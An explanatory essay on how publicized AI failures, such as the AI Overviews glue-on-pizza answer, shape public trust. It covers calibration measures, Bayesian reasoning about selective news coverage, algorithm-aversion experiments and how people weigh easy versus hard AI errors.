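# How publicized AI failures shape public trust, and whether that trust matches reliability

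## What calibrated trust is and what one reported failure can show

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off (Fortune, 2024). Screenshots of such answers spread across social media, where people who had never used the feature could see it fail. How much should one of these screenshots lower their trust in the feature's next answer?

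Researchers have studied trust in machines since at least the 1970s. Much of the early work concerned autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers, and it found that people sometimes trusted machines too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) drew this work together and supplied much of the vocabulary that the field still uses. It focused on appropriate trust, which may be more or less trust than people now have.

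People can learn of a failure by seeing it while using or observing the system (a witnessed failure) or through news or social media (a publicized failure). Lee and See argue that a person's initial trust can come from reputation and gossip as well as from direct experience. But the two routes give people very different amounts of information.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or acting on the answer. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they think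 poorly of. A poll showing falling trust therefore does not contradict data showing growing use.

Comparing trust with a machine's record requires a numerical measure of trust. Here, trust means a person's expectation that a system will do what they need, which they state in a survey or reveal in a bet. The everyday meaning also includes feelings about the company behind the product.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds on a stated set of tasks, so any measure of it depends on which tasks are chosen. The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches for The New York Times and found 85% of the answers accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Google objected that the test questions did not resemble what people search for. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's explanation of the 2024 episode, instead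 reports how often harmful, obscene or otherwise policy-breaking content appeared, which was on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Both figures could be right, but neither gives the rate of answers as absurd as the one about glue.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches reliability, so the things a person trusts at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

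### Four tests of trust

Lee and See break appropriate trust into parts, and each part gives a test to apply to any publicized failure.

1. Is the average level of trust right? This is calibration in the plain sense. If people expect 95% of answers to be correct and 85% are, trust is too high, and a scandal that lowers it may do some good.
2. Does trust change as the system changes? Lee and See's term is temporal specificity. Someone who formed a view of AI Overviews from the glue answer and never revised it would have missed the improvement that Oumi measured.
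3. Does trust differ between better and worse systems? Lee and See call this resolution. Where it is poor, a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, and people treat a good product and a bad one much alike.
4. Does trust differ between tasks? The term is functional specificity. In Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, the example is legal work: American ethics guidance tells lawyers to check an AI tool's output in proportion to the tool and the task, which presupposes that they know where the tool is weak.

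A survey that asks how much people trust "AI" is nearly useless for the last three tests. It is weak even for the first, because "AI" has no single level of reliability to compare the answers with. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes the same criticism of laboratory research, much of which still measures trust with one overall self-rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and reliability. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that objectively measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice, and kept 22 of 729 search results.

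According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how far users rely on it. Researchers studying a real incident cannot vary the system's trustworthiness, so they need an independent measurement of its reliability, on relevant tasks and at about the right time. Without one, they cannot classify a fall in trust as either a correction or a mistake.

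### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure is bias:

bias = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive figure means overtrust and a negative one distrust. Bias can hide a lot, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error deals with this by sorting answers into bins according to how confident the person was, and then averaging the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

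Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this measure to study the calibration gap, the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. They note that the measure's main weakness is that it takes the absolute value of each error, so it cannot distinguish too much trust from too little.

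Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Ana is 90% confident in every answer. Ben is 90% confident in 50 of them and 50% confident in the other 50, but the chatbot gets 35 right in each group of 50. Chloe is 70% confident in every answer.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Bias | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 70% | +20 points | 20 points |
| Ben | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 points |
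| Chloe | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |

Ben's average is perfect, but his individual judgments are as far off as Ana's. Chloe scores perfectly on both measures, yet she cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. With ties counted as half, Ana, Ben and Chloe all score 0.5.

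If a news story lowers everyone's confidence by 20 points, Ana drops to 70% and becomes perfectly calibrated, while Chloe drops to 50% and now underrates the chatbot by 20 points. Their trust fell by the same amount, so the size of the fall can't show whether a person's calibration improved or worsened.

### A failure seen at first hand

It is easier to work out how far a user's trust should fall when she sees a failure herself than when she hears about one. Suppose she thinks a system fails on about 10% of her tasks, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen two failures in 20 tries. Statisticians can write her opinion as a Beta(2,18) distribution, a spread of possible error rates whose mean is 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 10%. Each new failure adds one to the first number, and each success adds one to the second.

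She tries the system once, on a task picked at random from those she cares about, and it fails. Her belief about its failure rate becomes Beta(3,18), with a mean of 3 ÷ 21, or 14.3%. Had it succeeded, the mean would have fallen only to 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. A failure shifts her estimate by more than four points and a success by half a point, even though she gives the two equal weight. After the failure, she would need nine successes in a row to get back to 10%. It is therefore reasonable, up to a point, to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

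How much one failure changes her estimated failure rate depends on how much experience she already had. With ten times the experience, Beta(20,180), the same failure raises her estimate from 10% to 10.4%. With a tenth of it, Beta(0.2,1.8), her estimate rises from 10% to 40%. So two people can react very differently to the same error and both be reasoning well.

Real people seem to go further than this. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a Beta model to 39 people who each worked through 100 trials with simulated drones. The drones' threat detectors were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the participants reported their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang let successes and failures carry different weights, and for most participants the failures weighed more. In their model this has a lasting effect. After many trials trust settles at

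(reliability × success weight) ÷ (reliability × success weight + failure rate × failure weight)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust ends up matching the machine's reliability. Guo and Yang use a success weight of 20 and a failure weight of 50 in an illustration. With those weights, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time ends up at about 78%. More experience does not close the gap, because each new failure is also overweighted.

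The simple version of the calculation works only under two conditions. First, the trial must be representative of ordinary use. During the glue episode, Google saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and a failure that someone deliberately looked for is poor evidence about everyday tasks. Second, the user must notice when the system fails. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about failures of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. A user who has seen no failures may therefore have missed some.

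### A failure in the news

Someone who reads about the glue has not drawn a random trial. Editors and social media users picked the case out because it was ridiculous, and the millions of unremarkable answers never had a chance of appearing beside it. Nimark (2013), in *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles*, gives a formal treatment of this kind of selection. He separates what people observe directly, statistics that agencies publish whatever the figures turn out to be, and news, which is likelier to cover an event the more unusual it is. Since coverage depends on what happened, the bare fact of coverage is evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

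odds after the report = odds before × (chance of a report if the first hypothesis is true ÷ chance of a report if the second is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the report should change nothing.

Take two hypotheses about a system. On the first, it produces an absurd error once in 10,000 uses. On the second, it does so once in 1,000,000 uses, which makes it a hundred times better. Suppose that one absurd error in 50 gets reported. This is close to a guess in Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), a blog essay on media bias, which assumes fifty uncovered cases of police brutality for each one in the news. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one report is very nearly

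1 − e^(−uses × error rate × share reported)

The table compares the two hypotheses at four levels of use. Its last column follows a reader who began by thinking them equally likely.

| Uses | Chance of a report at 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a report at 1 in 1,000,000 | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief in the worse rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 99 | 99% |
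| 1 million | 86% | 2.0% | 44 | 98% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 86% | 1.16 | 54% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

After 10,000 uses, a reported failure is unlikely whether the system is excellent or bad, but it is 99 times more likely if the system is bad, so one report should count as strong evidence that it is. After 100 million uses, even the excellent system will probably have had a publicly reported failure, so a report should only raise a reader's belief that the system is bad from 50% to about 54%.

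AI Overviews is near the bottom of the table. Google Search handles billions of queries a day, and even at one billion, showing a summary on one query in a hundred would produce 100 million uses within ten days. For someone who gets an absurd answer in a single ordinary search of their own, the ratio is 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000,000, or 100, however many other people use the product. On these assumptions, the absurd answer is very strong evidence for the person who got it but almost none for someone who reads about it in the newspaper.

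The Slate Star Codex essay makes the same point without algebra. If one in a thousand people in a group of more than a billion commits a certain crime, there will be over a million true examples. A writer could list them for months without showing that the group is unusual, because the examples leave out the size of the group.

The glue answer should also move general trust very little because absurd answers would be rare even under the worse hypothesis. A reader certain of that hypothesis would expect one absurd answer in 10,000, or 0.01%, while Oumi's figure for ordinary wrong answers in February 2026 was 9%. The absurd error matters to everyday trust only if systems that give absurd answers also get more ordinary questions wrong. They may, but the screenshot alone cannot establish that.

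The least certain number in the calculation is the share of errors that get reported. As a rough comparison from medicine, *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which the median under-reporting rate for adverse drug reactions was 94%, meaning that about one in 17 was reported. At that share, the ratio for 100 million uses falls to almost exactly 1. If only one absurd error in 1,000 were reported, the ratio would rise to about 10, and the story would deserve real attention. The share of AI failures that reach the news has to be measured, and it surely varies with how funny or frightening the failure is.

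### What a report can still reveal

Williams, borrowing from risk analysis, says a user needs to know not only how often failures happen but also how severe they are and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Users can learn a great deal about severity and detection from one documented case. The glue answer showed that AI Overviews could take sarcastic advice from a discussion forum and present it as a cooking tip. A similar answer, about eating rocks, came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Readers who had assumed that the system could tell a joke from advice learned that it sometimes could not. That is true however often the system is used, because a system without the flaw would not have produced such an answer.

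The case has to be genuine, though. Google said that a very large number of the screenshots were fakes, including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Where fakes are common, a shocking screenshot may appear whether or not the system has the flaw, so it is weaker evidence. A genuine case also goes out of date as the system changes. Google made more than a dozen technical changes after the episode, including limits on satire and user-written content, so the glue answer became evidence about a version people no longer used.

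Counting reports can distinguish systems that a single report cannot. In the example with 100 million uses, the worse system should generate about 200 reports and the better one about two. A reader who knew the usage and the share of errors that get reported could easily tell the systems apart by counting the reports. A complete lack of reports would also be informative, because the better system has roughly a 14% chance of producing none, while the worse one has practically no chance. For a mass product, then, the absence of any reported failure is much stronger evidence of a low error rate than the presence of one is of a high rate.

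Reports of AI failures usually omit the number of tasks attempted, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents and used a classifier to identify 4,367 that described a failure in how an agent handled delegated work. This 2.7% is a share of posts rather than tasks, and people post about what annoys or astonishes them, so it can't be used as a failure rate. Mittal and colleagues used the posts only to identify kinds of failure, and ran a separate study to learn how often users encounter them.

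Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate the rate of a much graver failure, in which chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users seek support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built largely from news reports, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. From usage data and OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this type rose from 4 million to 12 million. If these estimates are right, the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%, although the sixfold rise in entries, taken alone, would suggest that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's data, which Mengesha and colleagues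 extended to every other chatbot. With rough allowances for error, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and about a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising. It assigned the remaining probability to "unclassifiable".

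## Experiments in which people drop an algorithm after seeing it err

Guo and Yang's participants judged only machines. People usually have an alternative to a machine, if only their own judgment, so they also need to trust the more reliable option more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how watching an algorithm make mistakes affects which option people choose. Participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than participants who had not, although it was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Choosing a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm is called algorithm aversion. "Algorithm" here means any formula or rule that turns evidence into a forecast, and the models in these experiments were far simpler than a chatbot.

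### Betting on a forecaster

In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer at a business school. They saw the application details of real former students, including test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile among classmates. The percentile combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and later career success. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Chance decided what each participant saw before the bet:

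- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true result.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw each one beside the model's forecast and the true result.

Everyone then had to forecast the percentiles of 10 more students, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus for all 10.

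Study 2 put everyone in the model-and-human group and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b used a different task, ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers. They had 10 practice forecasts, followed by a bet on just one more. In Study 4, the alternative to the model was another participant.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Drop in share choosing the model |
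|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students | 361 | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 40 points |
| 2 | Students | 206 | 22.6 percentiles | 28.6 percentiles | no comparison group |
| 3a | Airline passengers | 410 | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | about 13 points |
| 3b | Airline passengers | 1,036 | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
| 4 | Students, rival is another person | 354 | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | about 24 points |

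The last column compares participants who saw both forecasters perform with those who never saw the model perform. The Study 3b figure comes from counts of individual choices. The others are estimates based on the published significance tests, assuming that 30% to 70% of participants chose the model overall.

*Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of course notes on replication, breaks down the Study 3b choices by group. In the control group, 54% chose the model, compared with 60% in the human group, 44% in the model group and 42% in the model-and-human group. Seeing the model perform therefore lowered the share of people who chose it by about 14 points overall, while seeing their own errors made no reliable difference.

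Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model and the human make forecasts, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in Study 3a the difference could have been due to chance.

### Better estimates, worse bets

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 in the model group. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 in the human group, which was not a statistically significant difference. In all four studies that varied what people saw, watching the model lowered confidence in it. Watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human made larger errors. Dietvorst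 and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake.

The data in "Algorithm Aversion" leave some doubt about how differently people react to a model's errors and a human's. In Study 3b, the control group, which had seen no forecasts, expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, while the group that had seen the model's forecasts expected 15. For the human forecaster, the control group expected 17, and the group that had seen the human's forecasts expected eight. Both expectations were about half as high among people who had seen the forecasts. People may have lost more confidence in the model partly because they had expected more of it to begin with.

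The expectations were also far too high. The model's actual score was six states and the human's was two. In Study 1, participants showed the same overconfidence when they estimated how often each forecaster would land within five percentiles of the truth. Each such hit paid $1, so the true rates can be calculated from the average bonuses.

| What participants had seen | Expected hit rate, model | Expected hit rate, self |
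|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Own results | 48% | 27% |
| Model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *True rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

The control group overrated the model by 29 points, while the model group, which had seen the model err, overrated it by only 10. Measured by bias alone, seeing the errors made trust in the model better calibrated.

The bet tests whether people put more trust in the better forecaster, which Lee and See call resolution. Only accuracy affected the bonus, so anyone who wanted the money should have bet on the forecaster they expected to be right more often. A bet on the human implies more trust in the less reliable forecaster, which is a calibration failure even if it follows a reasonable fall in trust. In Study 1, participants who overrated both forecasters would have lost nothing as long as they rated the model higher, but those who rated the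 human higher lost about 40 cents on average, from an expected bonus of $1.78.

This argument assumes that a bet reveals what someone believes. Participants in Study 1 who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to be accurate more often than they would be, by five percentage points, close to the true gap of four. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human forecaster, as did most of those who were equally confident in both. Some of them may have had sensible beliefs and failed to act on them, which would make this a problem of reliance more than of trust. Attachment to their own judgment can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in Study 4, where the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

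Dietvorst later proposed another explanation with Soaham Bharti. According to the business school Chicago Booth, they found that people will accept forecasts that are worse on average for a better chance of a nearly perfect one. A human forecaster, being less consistent, may seem to offer that chance. The 2015 results fit this explanation poorly, because participants in every group that answered the question thought the model was more likely than the human to be perfect. Among the participants in Study 3b who thought so, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

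### A small amount of control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Everyone read that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept those forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

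The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not adjust its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to either 10 or five percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. Those limited to two percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately than those who could not, because more of them used the model.

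Dietvorst and colleagues then let people use the model before deciding whether to continue with it. Those who could adjust its forecasts kept their confidence in it after it erred, and they were more willing to go on using it. This is useful to a company with a reliable product, but it doesn't show that people's trust better matched the model's accuracy. Being allowed to move a forecast by two percentiles doesn't help people judge a model that misses by 17.5, and it might also attract them to a bad model.

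### Trust before an error and tolerance after one

Algorithm aversion is sometimes taken to mean that people distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The measure was

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

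In a series of experiments, participants made a guess and could revise it after receiving advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards the human advice. The figures were 37% and 21% for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 38% and 26% for guesses about whom a stranger would find attractive. When 119 researchers tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they expected people to favour human advice.

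Logg and colleagues also used the 2015 airline task, but without showing participants a track record. Participants chose to bet on the algorithm in 88% of the bets against another participant's forecast and 66% of the bets against their own. This is consistent with the earlier work, whose control groups also either favoured the model or split evenly. It suggests that people often start with considerable trust in algorithms and lose some of it when they see errors. Seventy national security professionals were an exception. They gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

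*How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) reported that people judged bad outcomes less fair when AI was involved, although they were more tolerant of AI in one respect. In the first experiment, 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that ended in defeat. The surgeon or jury was either human or an "AI robot". Participants rated the fairness of what had happened from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.72 for humans and 2.28 for AI, a gap of 0.44 points. Participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome, and a statistical analysis found that this belief raised its fairness rating by 0.03 points, a small but statistically significant effect. The belief that the AI had performed less consistently lowered the rating by 0.10 points.

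The experiment had no stories with good outcomes, so some of that penalty may reflect dislike of robot juries and surgeons whether or not they fail. A second experiment, with 599 people, addressed expectations. In one of its stories, an AI or human interviewer rejected a job applicant whom experts had given either a 50% or a 97% chance of success. Participants judged the two interviewers about equally when the chance was 50%, but judged the AI more harshly when it was 97%. Jones-Jang and Park take this as evidence that people expect perfection from AI in particular. The test is indirect, because the percentage described the applicant's prospects and not the interviewer's accuracy.

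### Replications and meta-analyses

*Replication report resources*, from the same course notes, describes a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter as the only published replication of Study 3b. It found an effect similar to the original, which was about 14 points. This gives some support to the airline task result, but the much larger effect in Study 1 of the original paper has less support.

Other researchers have tested the idea with advice instead of bets. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice people cut their use of an automated adviser more than their use of a human one. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) similarly reports that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, and that a difference appeared only after they had seen the advisers err. Showing that an adviser could learn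 removed this difference. This fits a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that participants rated humans as better than models at learning from mistakes.

In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) followed people for longer and did not find the expected drop. Participants forecast river levels over ten rounds and chose how high to stack sandbags. Their adviser, either an algorithm or a human expert, made a severe error in the first round and gave good advice afterwards. The researchers could not confirm a larger fall in the use of algorithmic advice than in the use of human advice right after the error, and use of algorithmic advice grew more over the following rounds. Only 87 people remained in the analysis, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest initial effect. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods,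 which may have helped them recognize the bad forecast as an exception.

Two large meta-analyses examine more broadly whether people prefer humans to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (standardized difference of −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to humans. The size of the aversion varied with the kind of task and the word used for the AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not need a personal touch. Both averages include many comparisons in which nobody saw an error, so they cannot show how much an error reduces trust. Most of the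 experiments that test this support a sharper drop for algorithms than for humans, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the task.

### When the algorithm is the usual choice

In nearly all of this research, the human was the familiar option and the algorithm was the new one. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, varied which option was familiar. Participants read about a college that had long screened applicants with either human officers or an algorithm. The usual method had been in place for ten years, 85% of the sector used it, and the system depended on it. Participants then learned that either the usual method or the alternative had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 applicants who went on to drop out. A second experiment described a speaker factory where the tested method had missed 12 of 30 faulty products.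 The table shows how many participants still recommended the method that had made the errors.

| Usual method | Source of the errors | College (594 people) | Factory (605 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 55% | 48% |
| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 18% | 7% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When humans were the usual choice, participants were five to eight times as likely to stick with an erring human as with an erring algorithm. When the algorithm was the usual choice, that advantage disappeared in the college experiment and reversed in the factory experiment. Participants' ratings of how serious the errors were changed less. They still rated the algorithm's errors as worse, but the gap in the college experiment shrank from 0.8 to 0.3 points on a six-point scale.

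The cases were hypothetical, and Tariq and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Participants also did not learn how accurate the untested method was. They could reasonably have assumed that a method in use for ten years worked fairly well, or that replacing it would be expensive. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish a bias towards the familiar from a reasonable guess about quality or cost.

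If the results carry over to real life, people should become less likely to abandon AI over an error as its use becomes ordinary. Logg and colleagues cite weather forecasting as a field where people have grown comfortable with computer models after decades of use. Judek (2023), in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, found that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on how widely others have adopted it. But ordinary use does not seem to make errors acceptable. Even when the algorithm was the usual method, at least 69% of participants declined to recommend it after it failed. Because complaints about the seriousness of errors changed less than recommendations did, surveys could still show harsh opinions of AI errors while people keep using the systems.

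Familiarity could also make calibration worse. People might keep a long-established algorithm because it is the usual method, even if it misses more than half of the cases it should catch and may deserve to be dropped. This would be the opposite of the mistake in the 2015 experiments, where participants rejected a good algorithm.

### From track records to news stories

The participants in the 2015 experiments saw 10 or 15 results in a row, drawn at random and including the successes, so they could work out roughly how often the model was right. Someone who reads that an AI suggested putting glue on pizza doesn't see how often it gets things right. The experiments show that people can reject a better forecaster even when they have good information about it, but not how much a single news story would reduce trust. A story could do more damage because it leaves out the successes, or less because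 the reader loses nothing and did not watch the error happen.

Like a news audience, the model group in Study 1 saw the machine's errors but not the errors of the alternative. That group expected the model to hit 28% of the time and themselves 33%, but the true rates were 18% for the model and 14% for the people. Participants in Study 4 also wrongly expected to beat the model, though those in the airline task did not. Stories about AI failures often leave out how well people do the same job, so readers may also compare the machine's mistakes with an overly generous idea of human performance. Adding the human record might not change their choices. In Study 3b, people who had seen both records chose the model no more often than people who had seen only the model's record.

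The scenario experiments more closely resemble how people learn of AI failures from the news, because participants read about the failures instead of witnessing them. But Jones-Jang and Park measured fairness, and Tariq and colleagues gave participants an error rate, which most news stories lack. Neither team measured trust before the failure or followed up with participants weeks later. Participants in the 2015 study also placed their bets within minutes of seeing the errors, so that study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

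The errors also differed from publicized AI failures. A forecast that misses by 20 percentiles is disappointing but not bizarre, whereas a mistake that no person would make may lead people to doubt a system's competence at everything else. This can happen through human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for AI. Participants also bet on the same model they had watched, so the results cannot establish algorithmic transference, in which one algorithm's failure lowers trust in others.

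The all-or-nothing bet is also unlike most everyday use of AI. A person who reads about a chatbot's mistake can keep using it, check its answers and rewrite what seems wrong. The adjustment experiments suggest that this freedom helps keep people using an imperfect system. A publicized failure could therefore lower people's stated opinion of AI much more than their use of it.

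## Experiments on which kinds of AI error cost the most trust

The forecasting models in the 2015 experiments made ordinary errors, but chatbots can fail in stranger ways. ChatGPT could pass an operations exam from the Wharton business school and still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven mix of abilities the jagged frontier. A person who couldn't count to three would fail a business exam, so if someone made the same mistake, we would rightly doubt nearly everything else they did.

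In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people also reason this way about AI, as human projection implies. If they do, how much trust they lose after an error depends on how foolish it would look in a person, which may have little to do with how often the system fails.

### Why an easy failure looks like strong evidence

In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, success depends on the solver's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ. The probability of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners use models of this kind to score standardized tests. An observer who sees a failure doesn't know the solver's ability, but can work out how much likelier a weak solver was to fail that task than a strong one:

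weight of a failure = (1 − p(weak, δ)) ÷ (1 − p(strong, δ))

This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for news reports. The table uses invented success rates and assumes an observer who at first thinks the solver is equally likely to be weak or strong.

| Task | Strong solver succeeds | Weak solver succeeds | Weight of a failure | Belief that the solver is weak after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
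| Easy | 99% | 80% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 2 | 67% |

Both kinds of solver often fail the hard task, so failing it reveals little about which kind a solver is. But solving the hard task raises the belief that the solver is strong from 50% to 75%, while solving the easy one raises it only to 55%.

The reasoning is sound as long as weak solvers fail easy tasks many times as often as strong ones do. It isn't sound if easy failures are mostly slips. If strong and weak solvers both slip on 2% of easy tasks, an easy failure has a weight of 1 and is no evidence of ability at all. (Dreyfuss and Raux print their condition on failures with the inequality reversed, but their predictions require the version given here.)

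Applying the model to AI takes one more assumption, about how people judge what is difficult for a machine:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

At λ = 0 people know which tasks are hard for the AI, and at λ = 1 they assume the same tasks are hard for it as for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from an observer who uses human difficulty as a starting guess and has only a vague impression of what is hard for AI. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ is. For this reason they decline to call projection a bias. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would avoid the errors that projection causes, but might need far more experience to learn anything useful.

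An AI system's failure at a task people find easy therefore deserves special weight only if systems that fail at such tasks also fail more often at others. Researchers have to measure whether this is true, and the answer can change from one generation of models to the next.

### School mathematics

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. Its errors did not correlate with how difficult people found the problems. It failed about one in five whether nearly everyone or hardly anyone could solve them, so failing an easy problem was no worse a sign of its overall ability than failing a hard one.

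Dreyfuss and Raux claim that people judge AI by how hard a task is for humans, even where that difficulty doesn't predict the AI's performance. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and even in early 2025 they did not present its scores as a description of the best models.

To test this, they asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on a selection of the problems, with a bonus for accuracy. The average prediction was 80%, very close to the true overall rate. But participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its true success rate hardly varied. Their overestimates on the easiest problems nearly cancelled their underestimates on the hardest, so people would have seemed very well calibrated in a survey with a single question about trust in ChatGPT's mathematics.

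About 800 people then predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on another problem, and revised their prediction. As the model implies, a failure on an easy problem lowered predictions more than a failure on a hard one. The published regression implies a modest difference of about five percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one, compared with about 11 points when people judged a human solver. Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded, with a hard success raising predictions about 13 points more than an easy one. Success on a hard problem may therefore distort trust more than failure on an easy one.

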